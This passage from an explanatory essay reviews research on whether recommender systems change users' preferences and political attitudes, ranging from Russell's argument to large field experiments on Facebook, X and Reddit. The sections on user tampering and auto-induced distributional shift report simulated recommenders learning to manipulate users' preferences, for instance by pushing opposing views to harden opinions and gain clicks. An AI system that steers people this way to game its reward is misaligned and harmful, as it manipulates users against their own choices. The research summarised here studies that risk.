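Many economists would question this complaint, because they usually trust what people do over what they say and infer "revealed preferences" from choices. On this view, a man who tells a survey that he wants more foreign news but opens every story about celebrity divorces has shown that he prefers the divorce stories. It would follow that users gave the feed its direction, and that a critic who dislikes the result is objecting to their taste.

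This objection has some force against both audits. As Milli and colleagues acknowledge, survey answers may predict behaviour poorly or reflect what respondents think the researchers hope to hear. People may also find it easier to say they value caring than to read about it. In Twitter's own randomised tests, users spent more time on the site with the ranked feed than with a chronological one. According to YouGov's *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm*, Americans as a whole prefer chronological feeds by 46 per cent to 26. The heaviest users, however, prefer algorithmic ones by 44 to 38, so their stated and revealed preferences roughly agree.

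But engagement consists of several acts, which can favour different posts. In the worked example, likes favour one post and replies the other. In the data from X, reposts fit Democrats' values fairly well and replies don't fit them at all. To infer preferences from this behaviour, someone has to decide how much each act counts, and the behaviour doesn't determine those weights. Ranking by likes alone would lead to different conclusions about what the same people prefer.

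A reply to a post is also weak evidence that the user wants more posts like it, because people argue with things they would rather not have seen. This part of the explanation doesn't assume that users are mistaken about what is good for them.

The more ambitious answer does rely on a gap between what people do in the moment and what they judge best on reflection. *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* describes an experiment that compared recommendations based on what people actually wanted with recommendations based on what they ideally wanted. People were more likely to choose the first kind and enjoyed it more, but they felt their time was less well spent and were less willing to pay for the service or use it again. Clicks may therefore be a poor proxy for customer loyalty.

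Other studies have found the same gap with different methods. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), participants set up feeds according to the values they wanted to see, and the resulting order did not correlate with the order of their engagement-based feeds. The young adults in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) clearly distinguished posts that attract engagement from posts that an ideal feed would put first. *The distorting effects of producer strategies*, by Stewart, Arechar and colleagues, argues that the strategies of misinformation producers prevent engagement from revealing how much consumers want misinformation.

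Ranking posts by what people say they want has its own drawbacks. Milli and colleagues re-ranked the roughly twenty tweets each participant had rated, using the participant's answers. The new feed was less angry and less partisan, but almost entirely because it held fewer tweets from the participant's political opponents. It contained fewer attacks on the participant's own side but about as many on the other side. Twenty tweets is a small pool, and the engagement algorithm had chosen half of them. A platform could search a much larger pool for civil posts by opponents. Even so, a feed built on stated preferences might be more pleasant without being better for political argument.

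The objection is strongest for everyday material, where Milli's participants slightly preferred the algorithm's choices, and weakest for politics. It also leaves companies more freedom than talk of giving people what they want suggests. Many platforms already predict how users would answer a survey question about a post and use that prediction in the ranking. Milli and colleagues report that 18 experts from seven platforms agreed at a workshop that this can improve the rate at which users return.

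It is uncertain how much engagement a platform would lose by going further. In Stalinski's experiment, people who saw less toxic content spent less time on the sites, saw fewer advertisements, and moved some of their time to other platforms. Another experiment on Twitter, which Milli and colleagues cite, moved posts hostile to political opponents down the feed without reducing how much people liked and shared. A company that sees such results and keeps its weights has chosen to keep the tilt, even if it never chose to create it. All of these comparisons take users' current preferences as given, though months of ranked posts may have altered those too.

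## Whether recommenders change what people want

A feed that learns from a user's clicks may also change what she wants through what it shows her. Such a change is called a preference shift. If these shifts raise engagement, a ranking system could move people in a direction nobody chose, which would support premise 2.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell makes the best-known version of this argument in *Human Compatible* (2019), a book about keeping AI under human control. He considers software that maximises click-through, the probability that a user clicks on what it shows. Russell argues that instead of just showing people things they already like, the software can do better by changing their preferences to make them more predictable, so that it can show them items they will probably click on. In his account, people with more extreme political views tend to be more predictable, so the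 software learns to make users more extreme. Russell says this is already happening, and counts the resurgence of fascism among its consequences.

The argument holds only if a feed can change people's tastes, the new tastes lead to more clicks, and the software can detect this and act on it. Predictability alone would not help the software, since a user who never clicks on anything is perfectly predictable.

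### The user as part of the problem

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, put the argument into mathematical form. They describe recommendation as a Markov decision process, a standard model of repeated choices in which each choice affects the next situation. They treat the user's preferences as a hidden variable beside the state, but the argument is easier to follow with preferences inside it. The model then has five parts:

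- The state is everything about the present that affects what happens next. It includes the record of what the user has seen and clicked, and also her preferences, which the software can't observe.
- An action is an item, or a set of items, that the system shows.
- The reward is a number that the software calculates from observed behaviour, such as 1 for a click and 0 for no click.
- The transition rule gives the probability of each possible next state after an action. It covers any effect of the feed on the user's preferences.
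- The discount factor, γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much a later click counts relative to one now.

Training searches for a policy, a rule for choosing an action in each state, that makes the expected value of this sum as large as possible:

reward now + (γ × next reward) + (γ² × the reward after that) + …

Kasirzadeh and Evans use two students, Alice and Bob, to explain why preferences must be treated as hidden. Both have just joined a platform and clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice is interested in politics, while Bob clicked because his friends were in the photographs. Their records are identical, but Alice is more likely to click on an article about national politics. Reading can also change a person's interests, so a recommendation today can affect what they click on weeks later. A system can therefore raise its total reward either by matching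 items to a user's preferences or by changing those preferences, which Kasirzadeh and Evans call "user tampering".

Tampering with a user's preferences can raise a recommender's total clicks, depending on how many future sessions the total includes. Suppose a balanced feed gets 0.5 clicks a session from a user. A one-sided feed gets 0.4 for the first ten sessions because she finds it narrow, but by then she has adopted its point of view, and it gets 0.8 a session afterwards.

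| Sessions counted | Clicks from the balanced feed | Clicks from the one-sided feed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 13 | 6.5 | 6.4 |
| 14 | 7.0 | 7.2 |
| 100 | 50 | 76 |

A system that plans one session ahead keeps the balanced feed. One that plans 100 sessions ahead chooses the one-sided feed, which gets 76 clicks instead of 50. The choice switches at 14 sessions. If the sessions never end and future clicks are discounted, the system chooses the one-sided feed when the discount factor γ is above about 0.87. The reward counts only clicks in every case, so Russell's argument depends on the planning horizon. It also depends on the 0.8 click rate, which is an assumption about people. If this user never clicked on the one-sided feed more than half the time, that feed wouldn't get more clicks than the balanced one over any horizon.

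### Drift without planning

A system that looks only one session ahead can still change what people want. Suppose the one-sided feed got 0.55 clicks a session from the start, perhaps because its posts are more sensational. The system would choose it immediately, and the user's preferences would shift as a by-product. Or suppose the original numbers hold, but friends send the user one side's posts throughout an election campaign. By the end, the one-sided feed gets 0.8 clicks a session, so the system switches to it and keeps her on it.

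Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2023), in *From “Filter Bubbles”, “Echo Chambers”, and “Rabbit Holes” to “Feedback Loops”*, divide the feedback loop between a recommender and its users into three causal links. What users engage with affects what the system shows, what it shows affects what they think, and what they think affects what they engage with. The algorithm determines only the first link. The other two depend on psychology and on the rest of a person's life. The loop also has to level off at some point, because people have limited time, they also hear from friends and family, and some feeds have a final step that keeps the items varied.

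Planned and unplanned drift would look different in a platform's data. A planning system would get fewer clicks for a while, as the one-sided feed does in its first ten sessions, as it moved users towards whatever gets more clicks later. Feedback alone amplifies what people already click on and never gives up clicks now to gain more later. The remedies also differ, because shortening the planning horizon would remove the reward for planned drift but would not stop the feedback loop.

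### Simulated recommenders that steer their users

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020), Krueger, Maharaj and Leike showed that a program can come to optimize over a longer horizon without anyone designing it to. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in an algorithm's input data that the algorithm itself causes. If engineers score a recommender on how well it predicts clicks, the score rises when its predictions improve, but also when users become easier to predict or when unpredictable users leave.

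Krueger and colleagues distinguish three conditions. An incentive is present if some behaviour would raise the score. It is revealed if the program would learn that behaviour, given enough capacity and training. It is pursued if the program behaves that way. If a recommender receives no information about the later effects of its choices, an incentive to drive away unpredictable users may be present but not revealed.

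In one test by Krueger and colleagues, a program guesses two random numbers that average zero. The best guess is zero for both, but guessing above 0.5 for one of them makes the other less variable next time, so the program can make its later task easier by guessing worse now. Programs with ordinary training kept making the best guess. The researchers then trained many copies side by side and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, a method called population-based training. With large populations, the programs often learned to make the worse guess. Success was still measured the same way, but selection now favoured programs that had made their own later work easier.

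They repeated this with a simulated news recommender. The population-trained version predicted clicks more accurately, and users' interests changed faster and further with it. The simulated audience typically ended up with a single type of user. Some drift was certain because the simulation assumed that seeing an article always raises interest in its topic, but changing the training method increased the drift.

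Something similar could happen inside a company. If a team tests several versions of a feed for a month and keeps the one that brings back the most users, it selects for effects that take a month to appear, even if each version only predicts the next click.

Kasirzadeh and Evans tested a recommender that plans ahead. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time. Their program made 30 recommendations to each simulated user, choosing a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source each time. Based on some studies of social media, they assumed that people who see their opponents' posts become more attached to their own side. The program first showed left-wing users centrist and left-wing articles to learn the users' views. It then showed them mostly right-wing articles, which they seldom clicked on. Once this had hardened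 their opinions, they clicked on left-wing articles more often than before. The program used similar tactics on every type of user except centrists.

The result shows that a standard learning method can discover manipulative strategies when they increase reward in the simulation. Kasirzadeh and Evans call their model of polarisation greatly simplified. This strategy would fail if real people moderated their views after reading opposing ones.

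In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan and colleagues tried to measure how a recommender would shift users' preferences before a company releases it. They trained a model on records of what simulated users saw and chose, then used it to forecast how preferences would develop under a different recommender. Because people also change their minds for good reasons, the researchers had to decide which shifts to worry about. They compared each user's preferences with her starting preferences and with those she would have developed if the feed had shown her items at random.

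The table gives the average total engagement, followed by the value of the same chosen items under those two sets of preferences.

| Recommender | Engagement | Value under starting preferences | Value under random-feed preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short horizon | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long horizon with a penalty for shifts | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon system got the most engagement, but the items it recommended had slightly negative value by users' initial preferences. The short-horizon system shifted preferences in the same direction, but less. The penalty largely prevented the shift. Carroll and colleagues describe the resulting loss of engagement as slight, but it was about 30 per cent for the long-horizon system, which a company might not accept.

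Carroll and colleagues chose a simulation in which a planning system would act on its incentive to shift users' preferences. Simulated users behaved less randomly when they held certain preferences, so the system gained by moving them toward those preferences. The standard of comparison, the preferences users would have under a random feed, is also debatable. Someone who discovers the cello through a recommendation, and is glad of it, has moved away from those preferences too. Carroll and colleagues accept that their method will penalise some harmless changes. They also wrote that nobody had yet measured how much manipulative influence on preferences occurs in practice.

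### Closed-loop models since 2025

More recent work comes largely from control theory, the mathematics of steering systems that respond to their own outputs. Much of it builds on a 2021 model by Rossi and colleagues, with one user and two articles at opposite extremes of a topic. The user either clicks on an article or doesn't, what she reads shifts her opinion, and a simple algorithm uses her response to choose the next article. In the model, opinions became more extreme, which led to more clicks, even though the algorithm did not plan ahead.

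Davidson and Ye (2025), in *Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics Between a Social Media Recommender System and Users' Opinions*, extend this to many users on a platform like TikTok. Each user has an opinion between −1 and 1, and can like a video, dislike it or do neither. The system selects videos using the user's past reactions and viewing time and, in some runs, each video's popularity with other users. In the model, users who began with neutral opinions were more likely to become polarised, while a population that was already polarised did not become more so. Adding viral videos reduced polarisation.

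Users in most of these models simply respond to what they are shown. In *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025), they notice their opinions drifting and click less to limit the drift. A real user might do something similar by muting an account, but only if she noticed the drift.

*Optimal Control Synthesis of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks* (2026) applies control theory to recommenders that plan without any time limit. It works out when such a system and its users settle into a single stable state, which depends on the weights the designer gives to different aims. A follow-up, *Pathological Regimes of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks* (2026), examines what happens when the function the system minimises is no longer positive definite, which roughly means that not every departure from the target increases it. The best policy by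 the designer's own measure may then leave opinions unstable, or there may be no best policy.

These models assume an equation for how content changes opinions. They can show that a small change to a platform's aims might have large consequences, but not whether the equation describes real people. They also don't describe how companies usually work. De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca point out in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) that engineers have not traditionally designed recommenders as controllers of a changing population.

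### Freitas-Groff's question

In 2021, Freitas-Groff, posting on the Effective Altruism Forum as zdgroff, asked *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?* Freitas-Groff accepted that a sufficiently sophisticated system would do what Russell describes, but doubted that existing ones do. Freitas-Groff argued that making people more predictable is hard, so any gain from it should be indistinguishable from noise, or far smaller than the gain from showing people what they already click on.

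One reply pointed out that Facebook had experimented with reinforcement learning to decide which notifications to send. The commenter thought this made the worry more serious, but could not tell whether the system did anything that a short-sighted one wouldn't. Another commenter compared feeds with partisan news channels, whose regular viewers sometimes become more extreme. Freitas-Groff replied that the channels might be giving people true or false information without changing their underlying preferences. The second commenter doubted that anyone could separate the two, and asked whether a disagreement about abortion would be one of information or of preferences.

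The most persistent critic in the thread, who posts as reallyeli, offered a simpler explanation than Russell's. People click on extreme political content, so a system that maximises clicks shows it to them, and they become more extreme in a self-reinforcing cycle. Someone objected that it doesn't matter whether the software radicalises people "intentionally" if changing their preferences helps it score highly in training. reallyeli guessed that training would still produce a system that shows extreme content even if that content did not make people more predictable, because it gets clicks in the short term anyway.

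Kasirzadeh and Evans use almost the same test as a formal definition. They say a system exploits user tampering if, in at least one situation, it makes a different recommendation from the one it would have learned to make if recommendations had no effect on preferences. A feed could therefore radicalise millions of people without meeting the definition, as long as it would have learned to make the same recommendations without that effect.

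The debate over whether recommenders change what people want mixes three claims that need separate evidence: that people's preferences change while they use a feed, that the feed causes the change, and that the system earns a higher reward by causing it. Russell's argument depends on all three, and on the software having learned to act on the reward. Drift through feedback requires only a feed that changes preferences and then responds to the change.

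### Evidence that preferences change, and that feeds cause it

A platform's records are poor evidence of how people's interests change over the years. A user who watches more cookery videos this year may like cookery more, the system may have started showing her better ones, or she may have been unsure what she liked. *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried it?* (2026) treats preferences as something people learn from what they consume. In its model, people learn what they like through varied experience, and learn little from things that always come together. Someone who has only seen political news delivered with jokes can't tell whether she enjoys the politics. Her choices may look inconsistent or easily swayed even though her underlying tastes are stable.

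Evidence about the link from opinion to engagement is also mixed. Stray and colleagues report that people prefer material they agree with, but only weakly on average, and that strong partisans seem more likely than moderates to engage with the other side. In one study they cite, people who used white supremacist websites were twice as likely as Yahoo! News readers to look at the *New York Times* online within the same month. This suggests that some extremists read more than one kind of story, although people who reliably open their opponents' articles to get angry are also predictable. As of 2023, Stray and colleagues had found some support for each of their three links, but no study that joined them into a complete loop using consistent measures.

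A field experiment has since come closer. In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) studied a campaign on one of China's largest short-video platforms, which has more than 400 million daily users. In the spring of 2022, 28 celebrities recorded short videos telling viewers it was late and they should go to sleep. For about a week, the platform raised these videos' ranking scores between 1 and 5 a.m. for a randomly chosen tenth of its users. It stopped the boost for each user once one of the videos had appeared in their feed. Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others.

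The campaign backfired. Late-night use rose by 14.75 per cent and total use by 2.18 per cent during the campaign week, and use stayed higher for several weeks after the boost ended. Users' later feeds also contained more celebrity entertainment. These effects are large for one short clip, especially since only 18 per cent of the treated group received a reminder, compared with 2 per cent of the others.

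Luo and colleagues conclude that the system discovered preferences that people already had. Before the campaign, it had shown some users too few celebrity videos to learn how much they would like them. Their responses to the reminders supplied the missing data, and the system adjusted their feeds. Random assignment shows that the campaign caused the extra use, and the changes in the feeds support the explanation that the algorithm learned from that use. But a new liking for celebrities could produce much the same pattern.

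An experiment that Freitas-Groff suggested in the forum thread could help separate the two. It would give one group a recommender and another group none, then put both in the same environment to see whether they behaved differently. On the Chinese platform, this would have meant giving both groups the same feed after the campaign. If the treated users had still chosen more celebrity videos, their preferences would probably have changed. If both groups had chosen alike, the difference would have come from the feeds.

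The experiment shows that feedback can change behaviour in the opposite direction to the one people chose, without anyone having to plan it. The platform's official aim was to get users to go to bed, but its own algorithm turned the campaign into a reason to stay up.

### Whether deployed systems earn rewards for shifts

Few feeds seem to plan over weeks in the way Russell's argument requires. De Pasquale and colleagues wrote in 2026 that reinforcement learning methods for recommendation "remain largely experimental" and are not yet in wide use. *RecoMind* (2025), which proposes a way to bring these methods to very large platforms, describes the change from existing methods as costly and risky, and aims first at results within a single session. But Kasirzadeh and Evans report that Facebook and other major platforms had begun to adopt reinforcement learning recommenders.

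But companies can pursue long-term results without it. Pinterest, where users collect images called pins, has published unusually detailed accounts of how it does this. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) describes ranking pins partly by the chance that a user will save them and later return to them. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (Wang, Ryzner and colleagues, 2026) describes a broader system that now runs on Pinterest's home feed, search, related pins and notifications.

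Wang and colleagues define an ideal objective much like the sum in the decision problem, with a reward whenever a user returns. Because returns are rare, late and hard to attribute to any one pin, they looked for earlier behaviour that predicts them. Among people who had been active on at most one day in each of the previous two weeks, they compared those who soon became regular users with those who did not. Saving pins, following chains of related pins and exploring several subjects in depth were more common among those who became regular users. Skimming many subjects was less common among them, after allowing for how much each person had seen. The ranking model was then trained to predict the promising behaviour, and those predictions were added to its score.

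One of the new rewards applies when a user engages with a pin unlike every cluster of her past interests. Such examples count double in training. In a live test, the share of weekly users who engaged with two or more kinds of interest rose by 0.18 per cent, and time spent rose by 0.15 per cent. These are small relative changes over a few weeks, and they could add up or fade over years.

Pinterest's system therefore receives a reward when people engage with pins outside their established interests. This finding is weaker than Russell's claim, and the change is towards broader tastes, whereas Russell predicted narrower and more extreme ones. The test also doesn't show whether users acquired new interests or the system found interests they already had. The system receives the reward as soon as a user engages with the pin, whether or not her preferences change afterwards, so the ranking model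 would probably learn much the same policy if her tastes were fixed.

The longer horizon comes mostly from the engineers. They chose rewards that predict return visits, tested them for weeks and revised those with bad results. An early version penalised pins that people opened and left within a second. It improved the overall figures for the home feed, but longer measurement showed occasional users becoming less active, so the team set a different threshold for them. People at Pinterest chose to broaden users' interests, which counts against premise 2 in this case, although nobody at the company chose which new interests each user would take up.

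## What experiments on feeds have found about political attitudes

A feed's effects on political attitudes are easier to test than its effects on what people like, which are hard to see in a platform's records. Researchers can change the feeds of some volunteers, leave the others alone and give everyone the same survey afterwards. If the changed feeds are assigned at random, the two groups should otherwise differ only by chance. Since 2020, researchers have run several such experiments on Facebook, Instagram, Reddit and X, all with Americans and mostly around an election. These experiments are the best evidence about the part of premise 1 that concerns what people think.

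Most of the experiments measure affective polarisation, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own political side and the other. They usually use a "feeling thermometer", on which people rate Democrats and Republicans from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm). Someone who gives her own party 75 and the other party 35 has a gap of 40 degrees.

### Facebook and Instagram in the 2020 election

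In the autumn of 2020, academics and Meta staff ran a set of experiments on users who had agreed to take part. In one, reported in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023), some Facebook and Instagram users had their ranked feed replaced with a chronological one for three months. They spent much less time on the platforms, and saw more political material and more material from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook, they also saw fewer uncivil posts and more posts from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences.

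Guess and colleagues found no significant effect on participants' affective polarisation, polarisation over issues, political knowledge or the other main attitudes. The samples were large enough to detect a shift in affective polarisation as small as about 0.03 standard deviations.

In a companion experiment, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023, *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*) tested whether people become polarised because they mostly hear from their own side. The experiment covered 23,377 Facebook users from late September to late December 2020. For half of them, the software moved posts from like-minded friends, pages and groups down the feed. The share of posts from these sources fell from 53.7 to 36.2 per cent. Posts from sources with no clear leaning filled most of the gap, and the share from the other side rose only from 20.7 to 27.9 per cent.

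Again, attitudes did not measurably change. The eight main measures included affective polarisation, extremity of views and belief in claims that suited the user's party. Seven of the eight estimates were within 0.03 standard deviations of zero, and Nyhan and colleagues could rule out effects of 0.12 or more on all eight measures. None of 272 estimates for particular groups, such as strong ideologues or people with little knowledge of politics, was significant. A third experiment removed reshared posts from Facebook feeds, with no detectable effect on beliefs or opinions.

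Meta could not block publication, and the academics took no payment from it and had the final say over the analysis, which eases the obvious worry about the company's involvement. A more serious limit is that the feeds contained little politics. Political posts made up 6.9 per cent of what the median American user saw on Facebook, so most of the like-minded posts that moved down were about something else. The share of uncivil posts fell from 3.15 to 2.81 per cent, a drop of about one post a day. Participants also had television, friends and other websites, and persuading anyone is hard in the last weeks of a presidential campaign.

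The chronological feed is also an imprecise test because it changed more than one kind of content at once. It showed people more untrustworthy material and, on Facebook, less incivility. If the first change made some people more hostile and the second made others less hostile, the average effect could be zero even though the feed affected both groups. We can't tell from the data whether this happened, but a null result for a whole feed doesn't rule out effects from parts of it.

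### How to read the effect sizes

Researchers report results in standard deviations so they can compare questions with different scales. Suppose attitudes follow a bell curve, and 100 people with unchanged feeds stand in a line from most liberal to most conservative. A shift of 0.12 standard deviations to the right would move someone from the middle of the line to about 55th place, and a shift of 0.03 would move her to about 51st. The reported shifts are averages, so the same result could mean that everyone shifted slightly or that a few people shifted a lot.

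Each estimate also has a 95 per cent confidence interval, the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well. If a team repeated an experiment many times, about 95 per cent of the intervals would contain the true average effect. Researchers usually call a result significant if its interval excludes zero. An interval from −0.03 to 0.03 and one from −0.5 to 0.5 both count as null results, but the narrow one rules out all but tiny effects and the wide one rules out very little. The Meta experiments mostly produced narrow intervals, so they are good evidence that these particular changes, made for a few months, had little average effect on the people who received them.

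### Switching X's algorithm on and off

The Meta experiments took a ranking algorithm away from people who were already using it. Gauthier and colleagues also tested adding one, and found the shift in opinion mentioned earlier. In 2023, X let users choose between its ranked and chronological feeds. The researchers recruited 4,965 active American users through the polling company YouGov, randomly assigned them to one of the feeds, and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks that summer. Because they worked without X's cooperation, they relied mostly on participants to report whether they had complied. About 85 per cent said they had, always or most of the time.

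About three-quarters of the participants had been using the ranked feed, which was the default. The lottery therefore created two experiments. In one, some of the 1,206 people who began with the chronological feed switched to the ranked feed. In the other, some of the 3,759 people who began with the ranked feed switched to the chronological feed. The table compares those who switched with those who stayed on the same starting feed. Effects are in standard deviations, with 95 per cent intervals in brackets where the effect was significant. Positive numbers in the first four rows mean a more conservative position.

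| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| All policy and news attitudes combined | 0.12 (0.04 to 0.21) | 0.02 |
| Conservative policy priorities | 0.11 (0.02 to 0.20) | 0.04 |
| Investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | 0.08 (0.01 to 0.16) | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | 0.12 (0.03 to 0.21) | 0.01 |
| Partisanship and affective polarisation | 0.00 | 0.00 |
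| Use of X | 0.14 (0.03 to 0.25) | −0.06 |

Among people who began with the chronological feed, 25 per cent of those who switched to the algorithmic feed called the criminal investigations into Trump unacceptable, compared with 20 per cent of those who stayed. The difference is about one person in 18, with an interval from less than one in a hundred to one in ten. Those who switched were also 7.4 percentage points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, favourably (interval 1.8 to 13.0).

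Opinions about current events changed, but party loyalty and feelings about the parties did not. This is plausible, since many people settle on a party early and may never have thought much about a particular prosecution. The experiment is therefore better evidence that feeds influence opinions than that they make people hate their opponents, as is commonly claimed.

Gauthier and colleagues explain the difference between switching the algorithm on and switching it off by the accounts people followed. X's algorithm showed more posts by conservatives and political activists than the chronological feed did, and fewer from news organisations (11 per cent of the feed, compared with 27). People new to the algorithm became more likely to follow conservative activists, and posts from followed accounts also appear in the chronological feed.

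The researchers checked this by collecting the posts that each group's chronological feed would have shown at the end. The share from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher (2.6 to 15.5) for people who had spent the seven weeks with the algorithm. Long-standing users of the algorithm had presumably decided years earlier which accounts to follow. When they switched it off, they still followed those accounts, and their opinions did not change.

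If that is right, the null results from Facebook and Instagram are less reassuring, because experiments that remove the algorithm for experienced users may miss an effect that happened when those users first encountered it. But nobody has run the equivalent experiment on Facebook, and people there follow friends and relatives more than activists, so the explanation may not apply there.

The positive result also rests on the minority who began on the chronological feed. These people had rejected X's default, and they were slightly older, better educated and more interested in hard news than the others. Reweighting the two groups to resemble each other did not remove the asymmetry. But people who change a default may also differ in ways that a survey doesn't capture, such as wanting more control over what they read, and they may react differently to the same posts.

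The evidence on following is even weaker, because the researchers could see the followed accounts of only 556 people who began on the chronological feed. Of those who switched, 11.7 per cent followed at least one conservative account, compared with 8.0 per cent of those who stayed, a difference of roughly ten people. This difference fits the explanation, but a stronger test would switch the algorithm on for new users, wait, and then switch it off for some of them.

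Opinions seem to have changed mostly among Republicans and independents and hardly at all among Democrats, though the sample was too small to establish this. The results also come from one platform in one summer, and opinions might have shifted in a different direction, or not at all, under another owner or ranking formula.

Experiments that take people off social media altogether offer a partial check. Gauthier and colleagues note that leaving Facebook in 2018 reduced political polarisation, which would make sense if quitting removes the followed accounts as well as the ranking. But the measure of polarisation included how often people had recently seen news that helped them understand each party's point of view, and giving up Facebook affects the answer to that question. Without it, the effect was about half as large and no longer statistically significant, and feelings towards the parties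 did not clearly change.

### Moving hostile posts up and down

Researchers can change one part of a feed instead of replacing the whole feed. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues did this on X in the summer of 2024, using a browser extension that rearranged the "For You" feed as it loaded. They reported the experiment in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), which appeared in *Science* the following year. A language model checked each political post for eight attitudes, including hostility towards the other party, support for political violence and opposition to working across party lines, and the software counted a post as hostile if it expressed at least four of them. About a tenth of all the posts that participants saw met this test.

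The 1,256 participants were Democrats and Republicans whose feeds contained at least 5 per cent political material. After three days without changes, 727 of them took part in an experiment that moved hostile posts far down the feed for some people and left the feed alone for others. The remaining 529 took part in an experiment that added hostile posts agreeing with the user's side. Each change lasted a week, and participants took a final survey the next day.

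People who saw fewer hostile posts rated the opposing party 2.11 degrees warmer than their control group did (0.15 to 4.06), and people who saw more rated it 2.48 degrees colder (−4.79 to −0.17). Both effects are barely significant, and the true figures could be close to zero or nearly twice as large. Short surveys inside the feed gave similar results. They also showed anger about 5 points lower on a 100-point scale with fewer hostile posts and about 5 points higher with more. Effects on emotions were no longer detectable in the final survey.

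The software demoted about 85 hostile posts a day for the average user in the first experiment and added only about 11 in the second, yet feelings moved by a similar amount. This fits an earlier suggestion by Nyhan and colleagues that adding polarising material might have a larger effect than removing it. However, the intervals are wide, and the added posts came from other participants' feeds, so they may have been more striking than the ones users normally scrolled past.

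The large change to the feed also helps explain how these results and those of the Meta experiments could both be correct. Demoting like-minded sources on Facebook removed about one uncivil post a day, while Piccardi and colleagues moved dozens of posts chosen for their hostility. The two teams defined hostile material differently, so these numbers aren't strictly comparable.

Piccardi's team showed that the share of hostile posts in a feed affects how its reader feels about the other party. An algorithm that raises this share will have the same effect, and the earlier audit of Twitter found that its ranking favoured tweets hostile to the reader's opponents. But this experiment doesn't show that X's algorithm itself raises hostility, because everyone in it used the ranked feed and the researchers made the changes to it. When Gauthier's team compared X's own two feeds, affective polarisation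 did not change.

Piccardi and colleagues estimate that their effects equal about three years' growth in affective polarisation in the United States. The comparison covers only the size of the effects. The national trend has persisted for decades, whereas nobody knows whether participants who saw calmer posts for a week still felt warmer a week after that.

The researchers also conclude that a platform could demote hostile posts without losing much engagement, since neither experiment changed engagement significantly. That result does not rule out a sizeable effect, though. People shown extra hostile posts reposted 1.07 per cent of what they saw, compared with 0.52 per cent in the control group. The difference was not significant, but a company would care about it if it were real.

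### Five alternative rankings

The largest of these experiments tested whether rankings designed to be better would help. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, chose three ranking algorithms through a competition among researchers and added two of their own. The study ran for six months around the 2024 presidential election and had 9,386 participants. A browser extension either applied one of the five algorithms to a participant's Facebook, Reddit and X feeds at once or left the platforms' usual ranking in place.

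Several of the alternatives use bridging-based ranking, which favours posts that appeal to people who normally disagree. One of them, Diverse Approval, used a language model to rate from 1 to 5 how valuable and interesting a post would be to an average Democrat and to an average Republican. The post's bridging score was the lower of the two ratings. A post rated 5 for Democrats and 2 for Republicans therefore scored 2 and ranked below a post rated 3 for both, even though its average rating was higher, at 3.5. Bridging-based ranking is designed to prevent a post from reaching the top because of an enthusiastic or furious response from one side, which can happen when posts are ranked by engagement. X uses the same principle to choose which reader-written corrections to display.

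The table shows each ranking's effect on an index of affective polarisation, which combined thermometer ratings with questions about how comfortable people were having friends from each party. Effects are in standard deviations, with 95 per cent intervals calculated from the published standard errors.

| Ranking | Change to the feed | Effect on affective polarisation |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moves up posts and comments that show reasoning, compassion, respect or curiosity | −0.015 (−0.052 to 0.022) |
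| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Does the same, and moves down insults, threats and moral outrage | −0.042 (−0.075 to −0.009) |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaces the most political fifth of posts with ideologically surprising ones | −0.020 (−0.057 to 0.017) |
| Diverse Approval | Replaces political posts with ones that both parties' supporters would probably value | −0.011 (−0.046 to 0.024) |
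| Add News | Adds posts from 95 reliable outlets across the spectrum, up to 15 per cent of the feed | −0.044 (−0.077 to −0.011) |
| All five combined | | −0.027 (−0.051 to −0.003) |

All five estimates point towards less polarisation, and the combined effect is significant. Diverse Approval, the purest case of bridging, had the smallest estimated effect. This may be chance, since the intervals overlap so much that the order of the five is uncertain. It may also reflect errors in the language model's predictions of what Democrats and Republicans would value, which nobody had systematically checked.

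The combined effect is about a quarter of the shift in opinion that Gauthier's team found on X. On the thermometer, it comes to a fall of about 1.5 degrees in a gap that averaged 40. The thermometer result alone just misses statistical significance. Stray and colleagues liken it to Piccardi's 2.1 degrees and suggest that this line of research may be producing replicable results. But Piccardi's team measured only warmth towards the other party. In the newer experiment, people seem to have grown slightly warmer towards the other party and slightly cooler towards their own, in about equal measure, so only about half of the fall seems to reflect more goodwill between the parties.

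Trust in people generally rose by 1.7 points on a 100-point scale. The researchers found no significant effect on empathy with the other party, support for political violence, well-being or knowledge of the news, even among people whose feeds contained extra news. With ten main outcomes tested, one false positive would not be surprising, and the polarisation result is not strong enough to rule that out. When the researchers left out everyone who had used X in the two weeks before the changes began, the polarisation effect fell to −0.015 and was no longer distinguishable from zero. Leaving out only those who used X for more than five minutes a week made no difference, so it is unclear how much the result depends on X.

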